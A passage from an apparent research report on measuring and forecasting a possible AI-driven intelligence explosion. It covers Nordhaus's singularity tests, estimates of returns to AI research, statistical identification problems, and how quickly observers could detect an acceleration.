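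Nordhaus first checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods that were quickly getting cheaper. Across 89 categories of American spending since 1929, consumers shifted slightly the other way, which slowed growth by about 0.1% a year. He then ran six tests on production. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* still uses three of these tests and updates the results every month.

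| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result with data to about 2015 | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous; close to 1 | Dropped as too hard to measure |
| Rising productivity growth | No; it peaked in the 1950s | Neutral |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Yes, but 80% only around 2100 | Strong evidence |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | No; the ratio fell slowly | Dropped because theory allows either direction |
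| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Yes, but more than a century away | Mild to strong evidence on three measures |
| Large productivity gains that official statistics miss | No; they would have shown up in industries that use computers | Dropped for lack of regular data |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity is not near. He set the threshold for capital's share at 80% because growth in his simulation passes 20% a year at about that point. The share was rising by roughly half a percentage point a year, so if that trend continued it would reach 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years.

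The Stanford tracker now has 12 indicators, of which two show strong evidence, four mild and six neutral. Overall, it finds no decisive evidence of transformation. The tracker compares each indicator with its level in 2010 rather than with its earlier trend, so a "strong" rating is weaker evidence than it sounds. Capital's share of income, for example, is rated strong because it continued a rise that began long before modern AI.

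Productivity is the most direct test, but its growth is easy to mistake for the start of a boom. American output per hour grew by about 2.5% over the year to early 2026. According to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, growth of only 0.07% remained after allowing for capital and for firms working their staff and equipment harder.

Two of Nordhaus's negative or ambiguous results are weaker evidence against a singularity than they appear. In his own equation, output per unit of capital rises, so the ratio of capital to output should eventually fall unless statisticians already record better machines as more capital. A falling ratio is therefore weak evidence against a singularity. The elasticity test assumes that the ease of replacing workers with capital does not change. In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), capital and labour can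 be poor substitutes at any moment, yet runaway growth still occurs because the economy accumulates data that make machines better at one task after another. An elasticity below 1 in past data would not rule out such growth.

The tests are most useful for evaluating theories in which AI spreads gradually through the economy, since such theories imply decades of visible change in wages, profits and investment. The tests are of little use for evaluating theories of an intelligence explosion inside a few AI companies, because software there could improve a thousandfold before any effect appeared in the national accounts.

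## Estimating the returns to AI research from past data

An intelligence explosion inside a few AI companies might not show up in national accounts, but there is also data on AI research itself. If software progress has been steady, the returns to research, r, equal the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. There are several defensible ways to measure each rate, and the choice can determine whether r is above or below 1.

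### How fast AI software improves

Cunningham and colleagues give a simple measure of algorithmic efficiency, the computing power needed to match one old model. Between 2019 and 2026, the computing power needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700. By this measure, efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year.

Matching one old model gives little evidence about harder tasks, so most estimates come from statistical comparisons of many models. In 2024, Anson Ho and others compared 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. They studied pretraining, the main stage of training, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text. The computing power needed for a given result halved every 8.4 months, so efficiency grew 2.7-fold a year. People usually round this to 3-fold, but the 95% interval runs from 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

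Developers also improve the methods they use after pretraining, for example by training models to reason through problems. Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates for the whole process, 3.5-fold a year from 2025 and 10-fold a year from 2026. Even the lower estimate is very uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the 95% interval for that estimate in logarithms, which converts to between 2-fold and 37-fold a year.

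Hans Gundlach and others estimated in 2025 that pretraining efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year at the frontier and 1.5-fold a year at small scale. They retrained old designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the results to the largest training runs. They accounted for a total gain of 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700. The remaining gain, which is the same at every scale, was only 2.6-fold, or 9% a year.

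The 9% is too pessimistic as a forecast for a software intelligence explosion. Gains that depend on growing hardware would end, but researchers who already have very large computers could keep finding algorithms suited to those machines.

All of these figures concern training, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running them. In a second 2025 study, Gundlach and others used the prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to estimate how fast that cost fell. They tracked the price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they estimated that efficiency had grown 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. Unadjusted prices for a given capability fell faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the test. Part of that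 fall came from hardware and pricing, and part from developers spending more on training so that smaller models could do the same work.

### What counts as research effort

The simplest measure of effort is the number of people. Ho and Whitfill report that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year after it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year.

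To combine the two, economists weight each input's growth by its share of research costs. A company that spends its money well gets the same amount of research from the last dollar it spends on staff as from the last dollar it spends on computers. If computers take two thirds of the budget, 1% more computing power then raises research effort by about two thirds of a percent. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing, which makes the computing share 59%. Ho and Whitfill raise this to about 75% when they leave out staff who do no research and make other corrections, and they settle on 67%. With 3-fold growth in efficiency, and with growth rates written as natural logarithms,

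$$r = \frac{\ln 3}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} = \frac{1.10}{1.15} \approx 0.96$$

The same calculation with other choices gives the values of r below. The whole-sector column uses a figure from Tadepalli for the growth of research and engineering staff across all AI companies, about 23% a year.

| Yearly growth of efficiency | Staff, whole sector (1.23-fold) | Staff, OpenAI (2.3-fold) | Staff and computing, weighted by cost (3.2-fold) | Computing alone (3.7-fold) |
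|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small scale) | 2.0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, frontier scale) | 4.4 | 1.1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 3-fold (pretraining, all models) | 5.3 | 1.3 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| 3.5-fold (whole process) | 6.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.96 |
| 10-fold (whole process) | 11 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

The biggest differences come from how broadly one defines the field. Frontier companies started small and grew fast, while the sector as a whole was already large. Counting only the frontier companies assumes that nobody else contributed. But Ho and Whitfill point out that language models rely on residual connections, which researchers developed for computer vision and which pass information around the layers of a neural network. OpenAI also draws on academic research. Staff and computing power probably grew more slowly in universities, so including universities would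 lower the estimated growth of effort and raise r. However, including everyone would count many people whose work never reached a frontier model.

By contrast, the exact cost share has little effect on r. Raising computing's share of costs from 59% to 75% lowers r only from 0.99 to 0.93, because both inputs grew quickly.

Total spending can also measure research effort, but only after correcting for prices. Suppose a company's research budget triples while computing power gets 25% cheaper and wages rise by 10%. If two thirds of the money goes to computers, real research effort has grown about 3.5-fold. If efficiency grew 3-fold over the same period, r would be 0.87, but leaving out the correction would give an r of 1. Cunningham and colleagues note that no existing price index suits AI research. Companies also haven't published how much computing power they use to run AI systems that help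 with research, so every estimate leaves out that input.

### Fitting the whole record

Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort discards most of the information in a detailed record. It also gives wrong estimates when growth is not steady. If effort stayed constant for ten years, researchers' discoveries would still raise efficiency, so the ratio would be infinite whatever the true value of r. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares the ratio with three statistical methods.

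Linear regression starts from the research equation in logarithms:

$$\ln g_A = \text{constant} + \lambda \ln R - \beta \ln A$$

With many measurements, a statistician can fit λ and β directly. This fails if efficiency ever falls, because a negative growth rate has no logarithm. It also works badly if effort and efficiency rose together. In American productivity data from 1948 to 2014, their logarithms have a correlation of 0.974. As a result, the 67 yearly figures provide only about as much information for telling λ from β as three independent ones would.

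Maximum likelihood adds random shocks to the equation, so that every choice of λ and β gives the historical record some probability, and then picks the values that make the record most probable. It can handle setbacks and sudden jumps, but the estimates depend on the kind of shocks the modeller assumes. Bayesian estimation also needs a model of the shocks, but because it starts from a prior, it can produce an estimate from a single growth figure.

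Chess provides the best test of whether the choice of method matters. Volunteers lend their computers to Fishtest, a network that plays games to check proposed changes to the open-source chess program Stockfish. The number of tests per day provides a record of effort, which earlier chess programs lack. Erdil and colleagues converted Elo ratings into efficiency by treating about 99 points as a doubling of computing power. From 2013 to 2024, efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, a ratio of 2.4, whereas maximum likelihood gave an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

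The two answers differ because Stockfish's efficiency was not growing at a steady rate. With an r of 0.83 and effort rising by 23% a year, efficiency would eventually grow by about 19% a year. It grew almost three times as fast, helped by a jump in 2020 when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions. In the ratio, all of that extra growth counts as high returns. On the fitted value, chess research run entirely by AI would slow down, though the estimate is not precise enough to rule out an r of 1. The estimate also measures effort in test games, which leaves out programmers' time, and volunteers may have lent more computers when progress looked promising.

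For the American economy, maximum likelihood gave an r of about 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Bloom and colleagues found. But Erdil and colleagues could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. Their estimate therefore depends on assuming beforehand that researchers affect productivity. They could rule out a λ of zero for chess, because the chance of seeing such a strong link if effort had no effect is about 0.4%.

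For four other fields they had only an average growth rate, so they used the Bayesian method. They measured effort by the number of people who published on the subject.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Ratio of growth rates | Bayesian median for r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
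| Logic-puzzle solvers | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, and linear programming is a standard method for allocating resources. The high figure for logic puzzles has a weak basis. Its two-year doubling time is the usual figure for Moore's Law, applied to algorithms because another paper stated that they had contributed at least as much as hardware.

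The Bayesian medians are mostly close to the simple ratios, but this is weak confirmation. The prior allowed r to be anywhere from 0.03 to 37. A single growth figure could narrow that range so much because Erdil and colleagues chose a prior that makes steady growth the typical outcome, and under steady growth r equals the ratio. Stockfish, the only software record detailed enough to check that assumption, did not fit it.

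### Vision, reinforcement learning and language models

In 2025, Ho and Whitfill applied the same Bayesian method to AI, counting papers instead of authors. Their central estimates are 1.26 for computer vision (90% interval 0.73 to 2.09), 1.89 for language models (1.07 to 3.21), and above 1 for reinforcement learning. Chan and colleagues' r of 1.39 is based on these same three fields.

Ho and Whitfill estimate r for language models at 0.96 when they measure research effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power, and at nearly twice that when they use papers to measure it. Taken alone, the interval based on papers would mean that automated research accelerates. Papers leave out the computing power used in experiments, though, and OpenAI's inputs leave out research done elsewhere. Ho and Whitfill say it is not clear how best to correct for this.

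These estimates all describe a period when staff and computing power grew together, whereas only labour would grow in a software intelligence explosion. If σ, the ease of replacing computing power with labour, is exactly 1, r must be multiplied by labour's share of costs, which is about a third. The estimates then fall to 0.63 for language models counted by papers, 0.42 for vision and 0.32 for OpenAI's inputs, all below 1.

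Davidson and Houlden give a median of 1.2 for r, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They start from computer vision and adjust by judgement, which leaves their median somewhat below the statistical estimates. Their range is much wider, extending a factor of three either side of the median. There are good reasons to adjust in both directions, since counts of authors or papers make r look too high by missing the growth of computing power for experiments, while measures of efficiency make it look too low by missing gains in what AI can do. If probability is spread evenly over the logarithm of their range, r has a 58% chance of exceeding 1, but that figure reflects their judgement more than any measurement.

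### Whether labour can replace computing power

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how much more computing power AI companies used per employee as computing power got cheaper relative to wages. Their data run through 2024 and cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, and Anthropic and DeepSeek for a few recent years.

Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from the business database PitchBook, which does not separate researchers from other staff, and used rental prices for AI chips. They took wages from financial statements where possible, and otherwise from sources such as job adverts and salary websites. Their weakest figure is the one for research computing power. According to a news report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year.

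When the inputs are labour and total research computing power, they estimate a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would make labour a good substitute for computing power. The estimate falls to −0.10 (standard error 0.18) when they replace total computing power with experiments close in size to the largest training runs. A negative σ is impossible in their model, so this estimate is best read as zero, meaning that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

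An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose computing power becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by using 100 times as much of it per employee. Usage rose by the square of the price change, so σ is 2. Now suppose the largest training runs also grew 1,000-fold. An experiment of that size costs 100 times as much relative to wages as one of the old size did, and the company can run only a tenth as many per employee. A 100-fold price rise cut usage only 10-fold, so σ is 0.5. Computing's share of the company's spending rises under both calculations, which could mean that the company is buying much more of an input that became cheaper or that it can't easily replace one that became more expensive.

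Whitfill and Wu addressed several objections. Better research methods might raise both wages and the use of computers, creating a false link between them, so they repeated the analysis using only the differences in pay that local wage levels could explain. This gave estimates of 2.77 and 0.13. AI may already have helped with research in 2024, but dropping that year gives 2.64 and −0.13. Another objection is that researchers can learn from experiments a thousandth of the full size. Whitfill and Wu reply that this multiplies the number of useful experiments by a constant, which changes neither σ nor the condition for an explosion. This objection would matter if AI researchers kept getting better at learning from small experiments.

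The higher estimate is sensitive to the choice of data and method, although the paper describes the results of all its checks as qualitatively similar. The estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89 with a different calculation of computing prices. With data from 2020 onwards only, it is 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. Neither result can be statistically distinguished from 1, the value at which the long-run forecast changes.

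The lower estimate relies on Whitfill and Wu's assumption that research computing is a third of training computing, which makes the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run constant. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The ratio itself also seems doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

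Whitfill and Wu also argue that if total computing power were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should not change σ, yet it does. However, they calculated research computing from training computing, which weakens this evidence. A separate argument against a low σ is that computing power per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude without computing power or researchers becoming a hard bottleneck. This argument is good if the relevant input is total computing power, but weaker if it is the number of near-frontier experiments, which has probably changed much less. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems right.

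### Why capability and efficiency both matter

Every estimate of r so far treats a better AI as equivalent to more copies of a worse one. Tadepalli objects that, by the same logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He instead divides research into tasks, and defines capability as the share of tasks that AI can do and efficiency as how much work it does on them per unit of computing power.

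Suppose a company has $L$ human researchers and enough computing power to run the equivalent of $X$ more. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, the company's total research effort can't exceed either of two limits:

$$R \le L + X \qquad \text{and} \qquad R \le \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

Here σ measures how easily one research task can replace another, and Tadepalli assumes it is below 1. With 1,000 researchers and AI labour worth another 1,000, effort cannot exceed 2,000 however many tasks AI can do, because the same computing power has to cover them all. Only better efficiency raises this limit, and only up to a point, because people still have to do the tasks AI can't. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is 0.61, even unlimited AI labour cannot raise effort above about 366 times the human level.

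For progress to keep accelerating on fixed hardware with a fixed staff, both limits must rise faster than research gets harder. Tadepalli expresses this condition as two returns that must both exceed 1. Efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, as in the earlier estimates of r. Capability returns are the growth rate of the limit set by human-only tasks divided by the growth rate of research effort.

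For efficiency, he averages four estimates of yearly gains. He gives half the weight to the 3.2-fold fall in the cost of running models, and splits the other half equally among gains of 2.7-fold for pretraining, 2.5-fold for computer vision and 9% for improvements that do not depend on scale. The weighted average is about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at frontier companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, so the efficiency returns are 1.07.

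Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, here the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to larger training runs, which would not occur in a software intelligence explosion.

He then has to convert a longer horizon into a share of research work. He assumes that the share of working hours in tasks longer than $T$ falls as $T^{-k}$, and fits $k$ to METR's own tasks. With his value of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do. The capability returns are

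$$r_C = \frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R} = \frac{1.31 \times 0.46 \times 1.93}{0.39 \times 0.86} \approx 3.5$$

where $s$ is the share due to software, $g_h$ is the growth rate of the horizon and $g_R$ is that of research effort.

The value of $k$ is based on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and the longest took people 18.5 hours. Research projects can last for months, so the fit is weak evidence about the work that AI would automate last. Including tasks longer than one hour lowers $k$ to 0.52 and the capability returns to about 1.4. The σ of 0.61 comes from a model of economic growth, since nobody has measured how well AI research tasks can replace one another.

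To show the effect of these uncertainties, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from ranges based on the published evidence.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter constraint, as it was in 80% of the simulations.

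He also calculated which measurements would best settle whether an explosion occurs. Learning the exact growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty, on average, while learning all five other inputs together would remove 24%. The rest depends on how efficiency growth and the other inputs combine. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

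These percentages cover only the uncertainty inside the model. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, the bottleneck on which Whitfill and Wu found opposite answers. It also treats an AI with better research judgement than any human as only more efficient, and assumes that AI never takes over all of the research. The data also cover different periods, with staff figures starting in late 2022 and running-cost figures covering only April 2024 to November 2025.

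Even within the model, the efficiency returns are close to 1 largely because of how Tadepalli weights his sources. The running-cost estimate alone would give 1.36, and the gain that does not depend on scale would give 0.1. If the 10-fold estimate for the whole development process also applied to the cost of running AI researchers, the returns would be 2.7.

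## Checking whether the data can decide between theories

Estimates of r for AI research fall on both sides of 1. Longer and cleaner records would narrow some of these estimates, but even a perfect record can fit two theories that make opposite forecasts. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that the available data cannot, even in principle, distinguish one theory or parameter value from another. It is best to check for this before running an analysis, because a method that could only have given one answer provides no evidence for that answer.

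### Different theories with the same past

If effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, the historical record determines only the ratio of λ to β. For the American economy, Bloom and colleagues' figures give a β of about 3.1 if λ is 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4. The ratio is about 0.3 in both cases, so both pairs fit the past. But if AI suddenly multiplied the number of researchers by 1,000, growth would at first speed up 1,000-fold with a λ of 1 and 178-fold with a λ of 0.75.

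The form of the equation can be just as hard to determine. The same paper mentions an alternative in which the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers. Under this alternative, if a field expanded from 100,000 researchers to 2 million, its growth rate would rise by 26%, which would be easy to miss in noisy data. A further thousandfold increase in researchers would raise the growth rate by only 48%.

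When the data can't decide between theories, a fit typically gives a precise ratio but imprecise exponents. For the American economy, Erdil and colleagues estimate λ at 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82 and β at 5.42 with a standard error of 2.51. Their estimate of the ratio r = λ/β, assuming that λ is positive, is 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06. Calculating the correlation ρ between the logarithms of effort and efficiency can reveal this problem before fitting. For estimating the exponents separately, $n$ data points count as about $n(1-\rho^2)$ independent ones, so the 67 American figures count as only about three. The correlation is much weaker in the record of the chess program Stockfish, so the fit estimates both exponents more precisely, with λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, both with standard errors below 0.1.

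Labour and computing power present the same difficulty. In a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency, research staff and computing power for experiments all grew about threefold a year. Those figures give an r of 1 whatever weight computing power has in research effort, so the record can't be used to estimate the weight. But if AI multiplies research labour by ten while computing power stays fixed, and σ is 1, effort rises 6.3-fold when computing power has a weight of 0.2 and 1.6-fold when it has a weight of 0.8.

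More years of data will not help decide between the theories while the two inputs keep growing together. They probably will, because, as *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) points out, the same investment plausibly pays for both. Separating their effects requires data from a company or period in which one input changed without the other, or an experiment that deliberately varies one.

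Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress per year, which can mislead because training budgets also grew exponentially over the same years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that growing computing power may explain most of the progress that others attribute to a steady stream of new ideas.

### When effort follows progress

The research equation treats effort as the cause of progress, but people also put more effort into fields that are going well. Suppose extra researchers achieve nothing in some field and progress there depends on luck. If good luck tends to last several years, and each good year attracts more researchers, effort and progress will rise together, and the estimate of λ will be positive even though its true value is zero. The estimate will be too low if a company hires more people whenever the work gets harder, as Yudkowsky suspected of Intel,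 because high effort will then coincide with slow progress.

If effort changes after progress does, progress may be driving effort rather than the reverse. The usual remedy is an instrument, something that changes effort but affects progress in no other way. For the chess engine Stockfish, an example would be a power cut that took many volunteers' computers offline. Erdil and colleagues found no usable instrument, and they acknowledge that correcting for this problem could overturn their finding that effort matters in chess.

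Whitfill and Wu used local wage levels as an instrument to check their estimates of σ. The F-statistic, which measures the strength of an instrument, was 125 in their analysis of total computing power but 9.9 in their analysis of near-frontier experiments, just below the common threshold of 10. Local wages may also not be a valid instrument, because an AI boom could itself raise pay where the companies have their offices.

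### When the researchers change

Records of human research can show whether r stayed the same through earlier changes in how people did research, though they can't show directly that it will do so when AI takes over. For example, a modeller could fit Stockfish's record separately before and after 2020, when its developers added a neural network. If r changed with every such change in method, it would be optimistic to expect it to stay the same when AI replaces human researchers. The size of the change is also a concern because, as Ho and Whitfill note, economists designed the equation for economies where the number of researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas a software intelligence explosion would multiply the inputs by orders of magnitude within a few years.

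The changeover can distort the estimate even if r stays the same. Suppose λ and β are both 1, and effort and efficiency have been tripling every year. Then AI starts to help, and effort begins to grow ninefold a year. Efficiency responds gradually, because the research equation implies

$$\frac{d \ln g_A}{dt} = \lambda g_R - \beta g_A$$

where $g_A$ and $g_R$ are the growth rates of efficiency and effort. At first $g_A$ has not moved while $g_R$ has doubled, so dividing one by the other gives 0.5, although r is still 1. After a year the ratio is back up to 0.9. Someone who tracked only this ratio would conclude that returns had collapsed just as progress was speeding up. Cunningham and colleagues accordingly do not expect the ratio to remain valid if self-improvement takes hold.

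A record of efficiency also covers only half of the condition Tadepalli derives. The returns to capability must exceed 1 as well.

### Flexible curves and free choices

METR describes the length of tasks that AI can complete as growing exponentially since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits METR's data with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out almost exponential and then levels off. METR had put the inflection point, where the curve begins to flatten, far in the future, but Ge and colleagues found that it had already passed. They offer this as evidence that exponential forecasts are fragile, not as a forecast of their own.

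An S-curve and an exponential can both fit the same data because they start out nearly identical. At a tenth of its ceiling, a standard S-curve is only 10% below the exponential it started on, and even at the inflection point it is only one doubling behind. To check whether a record can be used to distinguish them, a modeller can generate artificial data from each curve and fit both curves to each dataset. If each curve fits the other's data about as well as its own, the real record can't show which is right. The quality of the fit is a poor guide, since Whitfill and Wu's two contradictory models explained 86% and 98% of the variation in the same 27 observations.

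Analysts also choose what to measure. Pairing published growth rates for AI software with measures of research effort gives twenty values of r, twelve above 1 and eight below. Anyone who expects an explosion, or expects none, can therefore honestly choose a reasonable pair of measures that supports their view.

Fields with clear records may also be unusual. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that they looked into many more cases than they published, and kept those where they could match a result with the research behind it. They left out the falling price of light, for example, because it depended on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they did not know how to count all that research.

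### Checks to run before trusting a result

The most informative check is to test the method on invented histories where the right answer is known. For example, r could be 1 under one theory and 1.4 under the other, in a field where effort triples every year. The researcher generates thousands of artificial records from each theory, adds realistic measurement error, and uses the method to pick the theory whose prediction is closer to each record. If the standard error of the yearly growth figure is a factor of 1.2, the method picks the right theory 89% of the time. If it is a factor of 1.5, that falls to 71%.

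If both theories have an r of 1, but λ and β are both 1 in the first and both 0.5 in the second, each predicts 3-fold growth. The method is then right 50% of the time, however accurate the measurements are. The same simulation shows that data from a sudden change in effort would help. If effort rose tenfold, efficiency would go up by 92% in the following month under the first theory and by 31% under the second.

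It is worth generating the histories with one kind of random shock and fitting them with another. Erdil and colleagues found that a seemingly small change in how shocks enter the equation substantially altered their estimates of λ, β and r. Their simulations of Stockfish rarely produced jumps like the real one in 2020, which suggests that their model of the shocks was not quite right.

Erdil and colleagues also tried predicting the later part of a record from the earlier part. They fitted two models to the first 80% of Stockfish's record, one in which effort matters and one in which it does not. The remaining 20% was about 16 times as probable under the model with effort as under the one without. They deliberately placed the split after the 2020 jump, because otherwise the comparison would mostly have favored whichever model happened to allow for large jumps. That reason is sensible, but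 they still chose the split knowing the data. Repeating the test with several split dates would show how much the result depends on that choice. Even if a theory passed, this would show only that it predicts human research.

When data are scarce, the prior needs checking as well. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues began with a 90% range for λ of 0.08 to 12.7, and a single growth figure narrowed it to 0.29 to 6.0. A modeller could repeat the calculation with λ capped at 1, the limit Ord gives. If the chance that r exceeds 1 barely changes but the forecast speed changes a lot, the forecast speed came mostly from the prior.

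The best way to prevent convenient choices is to write the refutation statement before looking at the data, specifying the measures, the years and the model of the shocks. When the records are already well known, an analyst can instead run every defensible combination of these choices and publish the full range of results.

### How many improvements reveal an acceleration

Li and colleagues calculated how much evidence an observer would need under nearly ideal conditions. In their model, improvements to AI arrive at random moments, and each one multiplies capability by $1+h$. The average rate is proportional to capability raised to the power ε, where ε = λ − β. Chan and colleagues' values give ε = 0.39, so a 10% improvement makes the next ones arrive about 3.8% faster. The alternative is steady exponential growth, in which improvements of the same size arrive at a constant average rate.

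A single short wait means almost nothing, because the waiting times in this model vary as much as their average length. The difference between the theories builds up slowly. Each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by

$$\ell = \varepsilon \ln(1+h)$$

so after $k$ improvements the two theories differ by $k\ell$. The evidence from each wait is roughly the square of that difference, and over $n$ waits the squares add up to about $\ell^2 n^3/3$. To keep the chances of a false alarm and of a missed acceleration both at or below a chosen level, this sum has to reach $4z^2$, where $z$ is 1.645 for a level of 5%. Solving for $n$ gives their formula:

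$$n \approx (12z^2)^{1/3}\,\ell^{-2/3}$$

For improvements of 10%, ℓ is 0.39 × 0.0953, or 0.0372, and $n$ is 3.19 × 8.98, or about 29. After 29 improvements, capability has risen about 16-fold. For improvements of 1%, ℓ is 0.00388 and $n$ is about 129, but capability has risen only 3.6-fold by that point.

The formula is exact only in the limit of very small improvements, so Li and colleagues also proved lower and upper bounds that hold for improvements of any size and computed the exact minimum. The times in the table, given in months, assume that efficiency initially grows at a rate of one doubling every 4.5 months.

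| Size of each improvement | Formula | Proven bounds | Exact minimum | Rise in capability by then | Average time until then | Average time left before infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 129 | 87 to 188 | 130 | 3.6-fold | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 29 | 20 to 48 | 30 | 17-fold | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 8 | 6 to 16 | 9 | 512-fold | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |

An observer can therefore detect an explosion made of many small improvements while most of it is still to come, but if progress comes in a few large steps, the observer becomes confident only near the end.

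The formula requires both r and β, because ε equals β(r − 1). With a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.36, r is still 1.39, but ε is only 0.14. The observer then needs about 57 improvements of 10%, which compound to 230-fold progress.

### Why real observers need more

The ideal observer knows the original rate of arrival and the value of ℓ. Li and colleagues suggest that an observer who doesn't know the original rate may need about 1.59 times as many improvements, or roughly 46 improvements of 10%, though they have not proved this. If ℓ could be any positive number, no fixed sample is large enough, because a sufficiently weak acceleration looks just like steady growth. So an observer has to decide in advance the weakest acceleration worth detecting.

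The ideal observer also decides only once, after a number of improvements set in advance, and knows that any acceleration began with the first of them. Real monitors would check the data repeatedly and raise the alarm as soon as it crossed a threshold. Each check could produce a false alarm, so they would need a stricter threshold. They would also have to work out when the acceleration began.

Observers also don't have a clean list of improvements. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. A day later the number fell to 719 because of a sign error. Anyone timing the arrival of ideas would have to decide whether to count this release as 719 ideas, 372, or one. In the theoretical model, improvements arrive independently, but real ones may come in clusters because one discovery often leads to several more.

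Even a correct alarm would not show what caused the acceleration, because a company that doubled its staff and hardware every year could also produce improvements at a rising rate without AI. But the minimum applies only to observers who rely on the timing of improvements. A company could also record how much of its research AI carried out, which might reveal the feedback sooner.

### Why the date stays uncertain

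In Li and colleagues' model, the rest of an explosion is always a scaled-down copy of the whole. Each improvement leaves the odds unchanged but shortens every later waiting time by the same factor, so the uncertainty about the date shrinks only as fast as the time left.

If each improvement doubles capability, the average time left is 4.2 times the current doubling time, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. The forecast is therefore 19 months (10 to 32) when doubling takes 4.5 months, and 4.2 months (2.1 to 7.1) when it takes one month. A government that needed twelve months to prepare and wanted a 95% chance of finishing in time would have to start while doubling still took at least 5.6 months, so starting at 4.5 months would be too late.

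The uncertainty is greater when the improvements are larger. The standard deviation is 37% of the average time left if each improvement doubles capability, 14% if each adds 10%, and 4% if each adds 1%.

These figures assume that the observer knows every parameter. Uncertainty about r adds much more. Li and colleagues used a distribution for r that matches a published 90% range of 0.73 to 2.09, and held β at 1.01. This gives a 74% chance that r exceeds 1. When it does, the smooth version of the equation reaches infinity after a median of 17 months, with a 15% chance of taking more than five years and a 7% chance of taking more than ten. The average wait is infinite because values of r barely above 1 imply enormously long waits. Better data could reduce the uncertainty about r, but not the uncertainty from the randomness of future discoveries.

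All these dates also assume that each improvement speeds up research as soon as someone finds it. Any fixed delay before deployment keeps capability finite at every date, as a minimum generation time does. In Li and colleagues' version, the logarithm of capability would eventually double about every 6.4 months, given a three-month delay and Chan and colleagues' values.

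## Testing theories against current AI progress

AI companies now automate part of their own research, so theories that fit the same history should begin to imply different things about the present. This can test the theories only if their proponents commit to predictions that can be checked while the answer is still useful.

### Making rivals commit

In 2018 Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas the world economy grows by about 3%. Christiano expects the slower doubling to come first, and Yudkowsky does not. The criterion is clear, but the question can be settled only once world output has doubled within four years or less, which is too late for an early warning.

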